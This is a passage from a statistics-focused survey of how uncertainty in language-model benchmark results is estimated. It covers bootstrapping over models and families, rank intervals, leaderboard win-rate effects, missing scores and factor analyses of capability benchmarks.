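| Items | Models | The same models answering other questions of the same kind |
| Models | Items | Other models, if those at hand are unrelated |
| Families | Items | Models from other families |
| Families and items | The list of benchmarks | Other families answering other questions |

When a study compares pairs of models, the bootstrap should also redraw models rather than pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examined whether models whose responses have a similar structure also make the same mistakes. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model belongs to 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 pairs. A correlation would have a standard error of about 0.04 with 703 independent pairs, but about 0.16 with 38 independent observations.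 Tieman and Markou therefore redrew the models 2,000 times. Less similar models shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, but the resulting interval excluded zero on only four.

### Two intervals and the claims they support

For some recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only bias result reported at release from this study's benchmarks was accuracy on BBQ, a social-bias test. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

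An earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. To check this, Desai and colleagues took BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23 after resampling the families 5,000 times. This supports the claim that, for language models in general, BBQ accuracy ranks models more like a reasoning test than like a bias test. Using absolute values probably makes the difference look slightly too small, because it inflates weak correlations the most. Even two unrelated rankings of 53 models have an average absolute correlation of about 0.11.

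The narrow interval comes from the analysis of individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the Rasch model twice, once with one ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.0323 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. Redrawing items 200 times gave an interval from 0.0319 to 0.0326 for the safety figure.

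The width of this interval is about 2% of the estimate, whereas the BBQ interval is slightly wider than its estimate. The two intervals are for different statistics, but much of the difference in relative width comes from what each bootstrap resamples. The item bootstrap resamples many thousands of items and keeps the same 53 models every time. Its interval supports the claim that these 53 models would show almost the same gap on other questions of the same kind, but it cannot show what 53 other models would do. Supporting a claim about other models requires resampling families and refitting the Rasch models each time.

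Both intervals also assume a fixed list of benchmarks. The average gain in AUC was 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, so a different mix of safety benchmarks could easily move the overall figure outside its interval. The BBQ result also depends on which seven other bias scores were in the collection.

### What counts as a family

The study mostly treats each version of a developer's model as a separate family. Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 count as three families, as do GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5. More than half of the families have only one member, so resampling families is not very different from resampling individual models. If successive versions from a developer resemble one another, the bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

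The 53 models come from only 15 developers. If any two models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, whatever their version, the effective number of models would be about 18, compared with 32 if only models of the same version were correlated. A rough correction for this and for the small number of groups would widen the BBQ interval, which would then run from about 0.03 to 0.27. The conclusion would still hold, but by a smaller margin.

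### Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few models

A resample of 12 models contains about eight distinct ones on average, and any given model is missing from 35% of resamples. Drawing more resamples doesn't change this. Hesterberg recommends at least 10,000, but only to stabilize the ends of the interval. With 200 resamples, the number Desai and colleagues used for items, the point meant to cut off the lowest 2.5% of results could cut off anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.7%.

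The bootstrap percentile interval for an average is too narrow for two reasons. The models in the sample vary a little less around their own average than around the true one, which makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) for n models. The percentile interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread itself. The t interval, the usual formula for small samples, accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying the standard error by 2.20 instead of 1.96 when there are 12 observations.

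The first problem can be severe when an analyst redraws within small groups. Hesterberg recalls a British survey of welfare cheating with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small. An evaluator who redraws models separately within each developer, with two models per developer, would underestimate the standard error by the same percentage.

One remedy is Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which cuts off less than 2.5% at each end. The share to cut off is

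Φ( −√(n/(n − 1)) × t )

where t is the multiplier from the t interval and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. The table applies this to several sample sizes.

| Models or families | Distinct ones in an average resample | Percentile interval for an average is too short by | Share to cut off at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 7.8 | 15% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 9.7 | 12% | 1.3% |
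| 31 | 19.8 | 6% | 1.9% |
| 53 | 33.7 | 3% | 2.1% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval covers the true mean about 91% of the time with 12 models and 85% with five. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) points out that a bootstrap interval for a mean is, on average, even shorter than the interval computed from the population's known spread. An analyst who prefers the method with the shortest interval would therefore be choosing the bootstrap because its intervals are too short.

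### Success rates and correlations

The bootstrap does worse when success rates are close to 100%. If all 12 models answer an item correctly, every resample also has 12 correct answers, and the interval has zero width. For the item that nine of the 12 models solved, the percentile interval runs from 50% to 100%, although the true rate cannot be 100% when three models have failed. The Wilson interval runs from 47% to 91%.

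*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found by simulation that with fewer than 50 observations and a success rate of 80% or more, the percentile interval routinely covers the true rate less than 95% of the time. Adding one right and one wrong answer to the data before redrawing is a simple correction that worked at every sample size and success rate in the study. For the item that all 12 models solved, the correction gives an interval from 79% to 100%, close to the Wilson interval.

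With very few models, a bootstrap interval for a correlation can be almost meaningless. For example, the rankings of the five models on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 had a rho of 0.9. About 10% of resamples contain no more than two distinct models, and with only two, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Since nine of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks, more than 8% of all resamples have a correlation of exactly 1. The top 2.5% of the results are therefore all 1, so the upper limit of the interval must be 1.

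### Corrections for few families

Economists have the same difficulty when their data come from a handful of states or industries, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for practitioners, draws on a large literature about it. A common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which never leaves out a group. To test for a trend in models' scores, an analyst fits the data on the assumption of no trend and records how far each score is from its fitted value. The analyst then tosses a coin for each family to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its deviations, adds the deviations back to the fitted values, and estimates the trend again. This process is repeated many times. If the trend in the original data is larger than nearly all of these estimates, chance is an unlikely explanation.

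*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014) develops a version of the bootstrap that performs well when groups are few, uneven in size and made up of very similar members. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) studies another version for a small number of large groups.

These methods are for regressions, so they suit trends better than rank correlations between benchmarks. They also limit how small a p-value can be. Five families allow only 32 patterns of coin tosses, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally large trend in the other direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 6%, so no trend could pass the usual 5% threshold.

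### Top scores and top ranks

Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a sample. The best of 12 models appears in 65% of resamples, and no resample can contain a better one. A bootstrap interval for the best score that models of this kind can reach would therefore have the best score so far as its upper limit, though the next release may well beat it.

Redrawing items causes a different problem for top ranks. Suppose two models are equally good, but one leads on a 500-item benchmark by one standard error through luck. The bootstrap draws its resamples from scores that already contain this lead, so the lucky model wins 84% of them when the right answer is 50%. A longer benchmark doesn't fix this, because the typical lucky lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009)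 found that when ranks are highly uncertain, the ordinary bootstrap gives intervals of roughly the right order of magnitude but not the right length.

The standard correction, the m-out-of-n bootstrap, draws fewer items than the benchmark has. This makes the resamples noisier, so a lucky lead matters less. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used it to correct the scores of top-ranked models, which tend to be too high because luck helped the models reach the top. In a simulation based on a benchmark of 500 software tasks, it reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 percentage points.

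For 500 items, their rule draws 268. In the example of two equal models, this lowers the lucky model's share of wins from 84% to 77%, still far from 50%. The rule's mathematical justification also requires many items, so it offers little support for drawing nine models out of 12. Xu and colleagues keep the set of models fixed.

### A correlation of 0.59 from 14 models

*Beyond Accuracy* compared 14 open-weight reasoning models on four benchmarks. The correlation of 0.59 mentioned earlier is between the models' accuracy rankings on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and CogniLoad, a test of tracking facts through a long text. Resampling the models gives a bootstrap interval from 0.04 to 0.93, so the two rankings might agree almost perfectly or hardly at all. Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.85, which shows that a bootstrap interval for a correlation can be wider than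 Fisher's.

The four benchmarks form six pairs, and the interval for accuracy included zero in four of those pairs. The study also resampled questions to estimate how precisely it had measured each model on CogniLoad. With about 1,400 to 14,000 questions per model, the intervals for the components of a model's efficiency were typically 3% to 5% wide. The set of models was held fixed, so these intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of models.

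The study mainly compares accuracy with efficiency, the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens of output. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy, and efficiency had the higher correlation in five of the six pairs of benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the same result from six independent comparisons, because every pair uses the same 14 models. The separate intervals for the two correlations overlap, but this does not show whether the correlations differ. A better test would resample the models, calculate both correlations in each resample and find an interval for the difference.

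At least 11 of the 14 models come from three developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft), so the interval, already wide at 0.04 to 0.93, is probably too narrow. Resampling by developer would leave about six groups, too few for a reliable bootstrap.

### Splitting the 53 models by release date

Desai and colleagues checked whether older, weaker models were responsible for their results. They split the set into 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and repeated nine of their analyses in each half. Eight of the nine results held in both halves.

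| Result | All 53 | Older 27 | Newer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within capability concepts minus agreement within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Refusal and over-refusal, correlation | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Format coefficient minus concept coefficient | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| BBQ accuracy, reasoning minus bias | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| OR-Bench, best capability concept minus over-refusal | −0.52 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

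The exception was OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that served as a control because its label seemed right. It still agreed better with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any capability concept, but with half the models, the interval included zero.

The split is good evidence that the main patterns do not depend on old models alone, but much weaker evidence that the patterns are changing. Although the BBQ figure rose from 0.12 to 0.18, the rise could easily be chance, because the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.08, judging by the interval for all 53 models.

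The standard for "holding" was also lenient for four of the nine results, which only had to have the right sign or stay below a threshold, with no test of whether chance could explain them. One of these was that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks. The correlations differed by only 0.04 in the older half and 0.06 in the newer one.

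The halves are not independent replications either. They share developers, benchmarks, questions and AI judges, so a flaw in any of these could produce the same result in both halves. Desai and colleagues tested for one such flaw by using a different judge for four benchmarks, and no result changed by more than 0.06. A stricter check would put all of a developer's models in the same half, but with 15 developers, each half would then contain only seven or eight independent groups.

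## How stable a leaderboard's ranking is

Most people see benchmark results as a leaderboard, a list of models from best to worst. The order can be unstable if the benchmark has too few questions or tests, or if some models are missing results. With some ranking methods, the order of two models also depends on which other models are on the list, and this problem gets worse as the list gets shorter.

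### A leader that depends on the other models

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other listed models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all tests. This measure can combine tests that use different scales, such as accuracy and summary quality scores.

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) examined an early version of HELM with 37 models and 16 tests. The top two models were OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL. Which of them came first depended on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a much lower-ranked model.

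Suppose three models rank in the order A, B, C on three tests and B, C, A on two others.

| | Mean win rate with C listed | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | |

With C listed, A beats both rivals on three of the five tests and neither on the other two, so its average win rate is 3/5 = 0.6. B beats only C on three tests and both rivals on the other two, so its average win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7, and B leads. Without C, A leads because it beats B on three of the five tests. Removing C changes the leader even though the test scores of A and B stay the same.

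C ranks directly below B on every test, as a smaller version of the same model might. B therefore always beats C, while A beats C on only three tests. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. A developer could also exploit this effect by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model. With ten copies of C on the list, B would have a mean win rate of 0.95, and A would still have 0.6.

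The effect is larger on a short list because each rival counts for more. Suppose that n models are listed and A leads B by G. A new model joins, and the share of tests on which A beats it, minus the share on which B beats it, is g. A's new lead is

((n − 1)G + g) / n

In the example, n is 2, G is 0.2 and g is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the lead becomes −0.1. A newcomer with the same g can reverse any lead below 0.4 on a list of two models, but only leads below 0.036 on a list of 12 and 0.011 on a list of 36. Since g cannot be lower than −1, the lead that Cohere Medium reversed on HELM was probably less than 0.03.

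### Plain averages and what they give up

A plain average of scores avoids this problem because each model's average depends only on its own results. Methods that use only the order of the models on each test can't avoid it without some other serious flaw. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a third option will sometimes affect the order of two others under any such method that works for every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences and does not simply copy one of the rankings.

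HELM's recent leaderboards use the average, labelled the "mean score". Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, released one such leaderboard, Long Context, in September 2025, and Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) presented another, for Arabic, in *HELM Arabic* that December. The HELM software has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to its documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*).

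The Long Context results, which cover 11 models on five tasks with very long inputs, show how much a ranking can depend on whether it uses mean score or mean win rate. GPT-4.1 is first either way. By mean score, GPT-4.1 mini is second and Llama 4 Maverick is fifth. By mean win rate, counting a tie as half a win, these two would swap places. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is seventh by mean score, would then leave Maverick tied for second with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the win-rate ranking.

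The mean score also has a drawback, because tests with a wide spread of scores dominate it. On the Long Context leaderboard, scores for summarising a novel range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so this task can change the gap between two models' mean scores by at most 0.013. One of the question-answering tasks, with scores from 0.35 to 0.70, can change it by up to 0.07. The mean win rate would give both tasks the same weight.

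Mean win rate also makes it harder to cheat by training a model on a benchmark's tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put that model first. For the 57 subjects of MMLU and 22 models on HELM, the median was 44.5 subjects with mean win rate and 16 with a plain average. For the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks with mean win rate and 13 with a plain average. A likely reason is that a huge score on one test can raise an average a lot, whereas a win rate counts only how many rivals the model beats on that test, not by how much.

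These calculations keep the list of competing models fixed, so they do not cover cases where a developer adds weaker copies of its own model. For a short list with many related models, the plain average still seems better, perhaps after rescaling the tests to a similar spread. The rescaling has to use fixed limits, because dividing by the spread among the listed models would make the scores depend on the list again.

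### Many questions but few tests

Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's early ranking, which used about 65,000 questions, hardly changed when they used a tenth of them. But even with all the questions, neighbouring models often swapped places when the researchers redrew the questions at random. Models two places apart were easier to separate, and a quarter of the questions was enough to keep the average error below 5%.

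The choice of tests mattered much more than the choice of questions. When Perlitz and colleagues redrew the 16 tests, the top models swapped places 22% of the time. Some tests combined several datasets, and the figure fell to 14% when they counted all 40 datasets separately. They concluded that it was pointless to discuss which model was best on HELM. The true risk of naming the wrong leader may be higher, because the bootstrap resamples the same results, so a model that led by luck tends to keep its lead.

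The mean win rate gives every test equal weight, so 16 tests provide only 16 results per model, however many questions each test contains. Suppose one model beats another on 9 of the 16 tests. The Wilson interval for the share of such tests it would win runs from 33% to 77%, so either model could be better overall. More questions would make each result more certain, but most of the interval's width would remain.

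As with the choice of models, this matters only if the tests represent a wider range of tasks, as they do when someone reads a leaderboard as a measure of general ability. A buyer who cares only about these 16 tests can ignore it.

Perlitz and colleagues used the ranking's stability to save money. Their method, Flash-HELM, tests a new model on a few questions first and adds more only if the model might belong near the top, where exact places matter most. On seven models they had not used to design it, the method reduced computation by up to 200 times and gave ranks close to those from the full evaluation.

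Newer leaderboards can also have too few questions. The Long Context leaderboard has 100 questions per task, and the models in second to fifth place have mean scores between 0.519 and 0.530. For GPT-4.1 mini, the three question-answering tasks alone contribute a standard error of about 0.015 to the mean score, which is larger than the gap between second and fifth place. GPT-4.1's lead of 0.058 over the second model is roughly three times the lead's standard error, so chance in the choice of questions probably didn't produce it.

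### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can report the range of ranks that the data allow for each model. The calculation starts with an interval for the difference between two models' true scores. If the whole interval is above zero, the first model is clearly better, and if the interval includes zero, the order is unresolved. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) converts these comparisons into ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

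The intervals for the differences between models' scores have to be wider than usual, because a rank depends on many comparisons at once. If 12 models were equally good and an analyst used an ordinary 95% interval for each of their 66 pairs, about three pairs would appear to have a clear winner by chance.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes between a marginal interval, for the rank of one model, and simultaneous intervals, for the ranks of all the models. A marginal interval requires only the 11 comparisons that involve that model to be right, while simultaneous intervals require all 66.

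Suppose that each of the 12 models scores 2 percentage points above the next, and that every difference has a standard error of 2 points, which is realistic for 500 shared questions. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the comparisons.

| 95% interval for | Comparisons | Standard errors either way | Gap needed for a clear winner | Possible ranks of the sixth model |
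|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1.96 | 3.9 points | |
| One model's rank | 11 | 2.84 | 5.7 points | 4 to 8 |
| All 12 ranks | 66 | 3.37 | 6.7 points | 3 to 9 |

The marginal interval suits a developer who wants to know the rank of its own model and chose that model before seeing the results. A reader who asks about the leader after seeing the results needs simultaneous intervals, because the leader is in first place partly through luck. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about any group of models that a reader picks after seeing the ranking.

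The same intervals show which models belong in the top four. A model definitely belongs if its worst possible rank is four or better, and definitely does not if its best possible rank is five or worse. In the example with simultaneous intervals, the first-place model is in, the models in eighth to twelfth place are out, and the other six could be either.

Even a clear difference may be too small to matter, so *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* also applies a margin that counts one model as better only if its accuracy is clearly more than 2 percentage points higher. With this margin, rank intervals that had been separate overlapped. In the 12-model example, it would widen the sixth model's simultaneous interval from 3–9 to 2–10.

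These intervals describe how the listed models would rank on other questions, so adding questions makes them narrower. Having only a few models is not a problem here, because each additional model adds comparisons and makes the intervals wider.

### No clear leader among 5,055 models

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) shows how wide simultaneous intervals can become. The paper analyses Open LLM Leaderboard data on how 5,055 language models answered 858 questions from six benchmarks. It uses a latent factor model, which resembles the 2PL model but gives each test-taker several abilities. Huang and Gu chose three abilities and named them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance.

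For each ability, the simultaneous rank intervals of the five highest-ranked models all included first place, and many spanned dozens or even hundreds of places. The results on 858 questions therefore gave no decisive order among the leading models, though the models may still differ in quality.

This many models form about 12.8 million pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons would require intervals of 5.9 standard errors either way, three times the usual number. The questions are spread across the three abilities. Misconception resistance depends mostly on 154 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. On a simple score from 154 questions, two models would need to differ by around 30 percentage points for a clear result. Leaderboards of this kind also include many variants of the same base models, and these variants are likely to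 have similar abilities.

Huang and Gu's intervals are probably wider than necessary. In their simulations with 2,000 models and 1,500 questions, intervals meant to cover all the true ranks 95% of the time did so every time. A less cautious method might separate a few more models, but it is unlikely to narrow a range of hundreds of places to one or two.

The same simulations show how much less precise a ranking becomes when answers are missing. The average interval covered 438 of the 2,000 ranks when the researchers kept 90% of the answers, and 1,444 when they kept only 10%. They removed the answers at random, which does not favour any particular model.

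### Missing results that favour some models

Missing scores in real tables often favour some models. A developer may report only the tests on which its model does well, or evaluators may run expensive, difficult tests only on the strongest models. Suppose a model with an ability of 2 logits takes only items with a difficulty of 1, and another with an ability of −0.5 takes only items with a difficulty of −1.5. Each model's ability is one logit above the difficulty of its items, so under the Rasch model both score 73%.

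Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem in four settings, each with 8 to 12 systems and six or eight items. The items were whole tasks or test conditions. Kang ranked the systems by average success rate and by ability in a fitted 2PL model, then calculated each ranking's Spearman correlation with the true ranking. Coverage is the share of system–item pairs with results.

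| Simulated setting | Systems | Items | Coverage | Simple average | 2PL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 12 | 8 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clinical drug trials | 10 | 6 | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 8 | 6 | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Kang describes a fall from 1.000 at full coverage to 0.809 at 67%, but these two figures come from different settings. Coverage alone does not explain the difference. The cybersecurity products faced items with a much wider range of difficulty than the language models did, and the average did better in the two settings with slightly lower coverage.

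Which results are missing matters more than how many. Kang designed the incomplete settings so that a mediocre system took only the easy items and the best system took mostly hard ones. In separate simulations with ten systems and ten items, Kang varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty. In the most extreme case, with 70% of results missing, the correlation between average scores and the true ranking fell to 0.24 when the missing results depended on difficulty. When results were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The 2PL model's correlation with the true ranking stayed at 0.993 or above when the missing results depended on difficulty.

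More trials would not correct the average. In the cybersecurity setting, its correlation with the truth was the same in all 20 simulated datasets, which suggests that it made the same mistakes each time. It ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth.

### How far the 2PL advantage carries over

Kang generated the data from a 2PL model and then fitted a 2PL model to them, and acknowledges that this design favours the method. The simulations therefore show that the method can correct for unequal difficulty when its assumptions are true, but not that those assumptions hold for real AI systems.

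The simulations also had far more data per unknown quantity than most AI evaluations. The cybersecurity setting had results for 32 pairs of product and attack type, with 500 trials each. Those 16,000 outcomes were for estimating 20 unknowns (eight abilities, six difficulties and six discriminations), or 800 outcomes per unknown. If 12 models each answer 500 questions once, there are 6,000 answers for 1,012 unknowns, or about six per unknown. A near-perfect result with eight systems in Kang's setting is therefore little evidence that a 2PL model would work as well with 12 models and a typical benchmark.

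Repeated trials helped so much partly because every simulated system followed the 2PL curve exactly, which real models do not. If a model's ability on a given item typically differs from its overall ability by 0.5 logits, and only three models have taken the item, the estimate of the item's difficulty will have a standard error of about 0.3 logits even with unlimited trials. The error will be larger if the three models are related and share a weakness.

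A 2PL model also needs enough overlap in the items systems are tested on to put all the systems on one scale. In Kang's simulations, every system had results on at least two items, and every item had results from at least three systems. If two groups of systems were tested on completely different items, only assumptions about the groups or the items could put them on the same scale.

When every model has taken every item, IRT has little to correct, and both methods ranked Kang's 12 simulated language models perfectly.

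When a leaderboard has few models, it may be simplest to run any missing evaluations. If a third of the results are missing for 12 models on six tests, this takes 24 more runs. Where that is impossible, an evaluator can compare each pair of models on the items both were tested on. This requires no estimates of item difficulty, but the result applies only to the shared items, and some pairs may share too few for a clear answer.

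## Factor analyses of benchmark scores with small and large sets of models

A single ranking of models makes most sense if one general ability explains most of their scores. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They use it to look for a few unobserved abilities, called factors, that would explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The evidence consists entirely of correlations between benchmarks, calculated across models, so it depends heavily on the number of models.

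### How factor analysis works

Suppose that a single ability f lies behind a set of benchmarks. After rescaling each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model's score on benchmark j is

x_j = λ_j f + e_j

Here λ_j is the benchmark's loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on the ability, and e_j is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72, and their correlations with a third benchmark with a loading of 0.5 should be 0.45 and 0.40. An analyst sees only the correlations and estimates the loadings from them. The average squared loading is the share of the variance that the factor explains, which is 57% for these three benchmarks.

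If one factor cannot reproduce the correlations, the analyst adds more. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit equally well, and the analyst picks one by a rule called a rotation. Depending on the rotation, a broad ability in the same data may appear as one large factor or as a correlation among several smaller ones.

An exploratory analysis leaves all the loadings free. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which benchmarks depend on which factor, then tests how well this structure fits. To choose the number of factors, many researchers use parallel analysis, which generates random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real score table. They keep only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors in the random tables.

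### Patterns that chance produces

The random tables are necessary because unrelated benchmarks can easily seem related when there are few models. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs. With 12 models, about two of those pairs will have a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, even if all ten measure unrelated things.

Factor analysis picks up such accidents and combines them. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. If ten benchmarks are truly unrelated, no combination captures more than 10%. For p unrelated benchmarks and n models, the share that the largest component captures by chance is roughly

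(1 + √(p/n))² / p

If ten benchmarks were uncorrelated, the Marchenko–Pastur formula predicts that the first component would still capture about 37% of the variance with 12 models, 25% with 29 and 16% with 156. The formula is an approximation for large tables, so the figure for 12 models is rough. Still, finding that one component captures a third of the variance among 12 models is not evidence of a general ability.

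A small set of models also limits how many abilities an analyst can find. Eleven components reproduce the scores of 12 models exactly, no matter how many benchmarks are included.

### Three factors from 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. In an exploratory analysis, three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not a single thing.

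The three factors' 82% share of the variance is too large to be due to chance. If the 27 tasks were unrelated, the three largest components would capture about a third of the variance across 29 models. It is much less certain that these three factors are the right ones, because the factor model did not fit well by the usual standards. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures the improvement over assuming that all tasks are unrelated, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures the remaining misfit, was 0.26, and the usual limit is 0.10.

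Burnell and colleagues expected this misfit because their sample was small. Based on a standard small-sample correction, the uncorrected RMSEA would average about 0.16 for 29 language models and 27 tasks even if the three-factor model were exactly right. Sample size could therefore account for much of the misfit, though perhaps not all of it.

A Bayesian factor analysis, run as a check, produced much the same three factors. The clearest difference was that questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, no longer belonged to any factor. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on the choice of method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, 21 of which came from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21.

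A few of those models account for much of the variation in the published factor scores. On the reasoning factor, two successive versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two versions account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores. On the language modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 and alone accounts for 56% of the variation.

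This influence also affects conclusions about what improves each ability. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between instruction tuning and reasoning. Without the two large InstructGPT models, the correlation calculated from the factor scores is only about 0.2, and its confidence interval with 27 models easily includes zero. They also found that model size was more closely related to comprehension (0.70) than to reasoning (0.51), but with 29 models a difference that large would arise by chance almost one time in five.

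At least one detail, the grouping of BBQ with reasoning tests, held up in Desai and colleagues' later check with 53 models.

### One factor from 156 models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, factor-analyzed scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, with loadings from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first factor would explain about 16% of the variance by chance, so 156 models are easily enough to show that these benchmarks have a lot in common.

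The analysis was meant to show that existing benchmarks are largely redundant and that a new set of tests adapted from neuropsychology would add information. The evidence for the new tests comes from only ten models. The models' scores on a test of completing visual patterns had a correlation of 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, and Haznitrama and colleagues describe the two as uncorrelated. But the Fisher interval for ten models runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so the test could still depend substantially on the general factor. Determining whether a new test measures a known factor requires scores from many models on that test, even if hundreds of models have scores on the old ones.

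### A general factor from 591 models

Larger samples come from public leaderboards that accept models from anyone. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used results for 3,862 models, downloaded from Hugging Face's leaderboard in March 2024. Many were near-copies, so Ilić and Gignac removed models with almost identical results, then models with similar names and the same number of parameters. This left 591 models and 12 tests.

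The researchers expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge, based on a theory of human intelligence. The confirmatory model failed because it required some variances to be negative, which is impossible. After exploring the data, they chose a model with a general factor across all 12 tests and a smaller factor for the reading and knowledge tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with usually 40% to 50% in human samples.

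This revised factor model fit acceptably, but Ilić and Gignac had adjusted it to the same data, partly by allowing an extra correlation within each of three pairs of tests. Checking it on a new set of AI models would be fairer.

The comparison with people is also uncertain. Nine of the 12 tests take their questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. Such similar tests inflate the share of a general factor. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests cover a narrow range but point out that the average correlation of 0.73 is higher than even the 0.55 to 0.60 typical among the verbal parts of a human intelligence test.

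They repeated the analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models, using looser rules about similarity, and got very similar results. This is good evidence that near-copies did not create the general factor. But names are a poor guide to ancestry, since two developers can fine-tune the same base model and give their versions different names. If the 591 models came from 30 base models in equal numbers, and the correlation within each family were 0.5, the effective number of models would be about 57.

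### Kearns and the effect of size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the apparent general factor is largely a proxy for model size. He used the leaderboard's second version, with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary exploratory analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. A curve based on the number of parameters predicted 47% of the variation in that factor.

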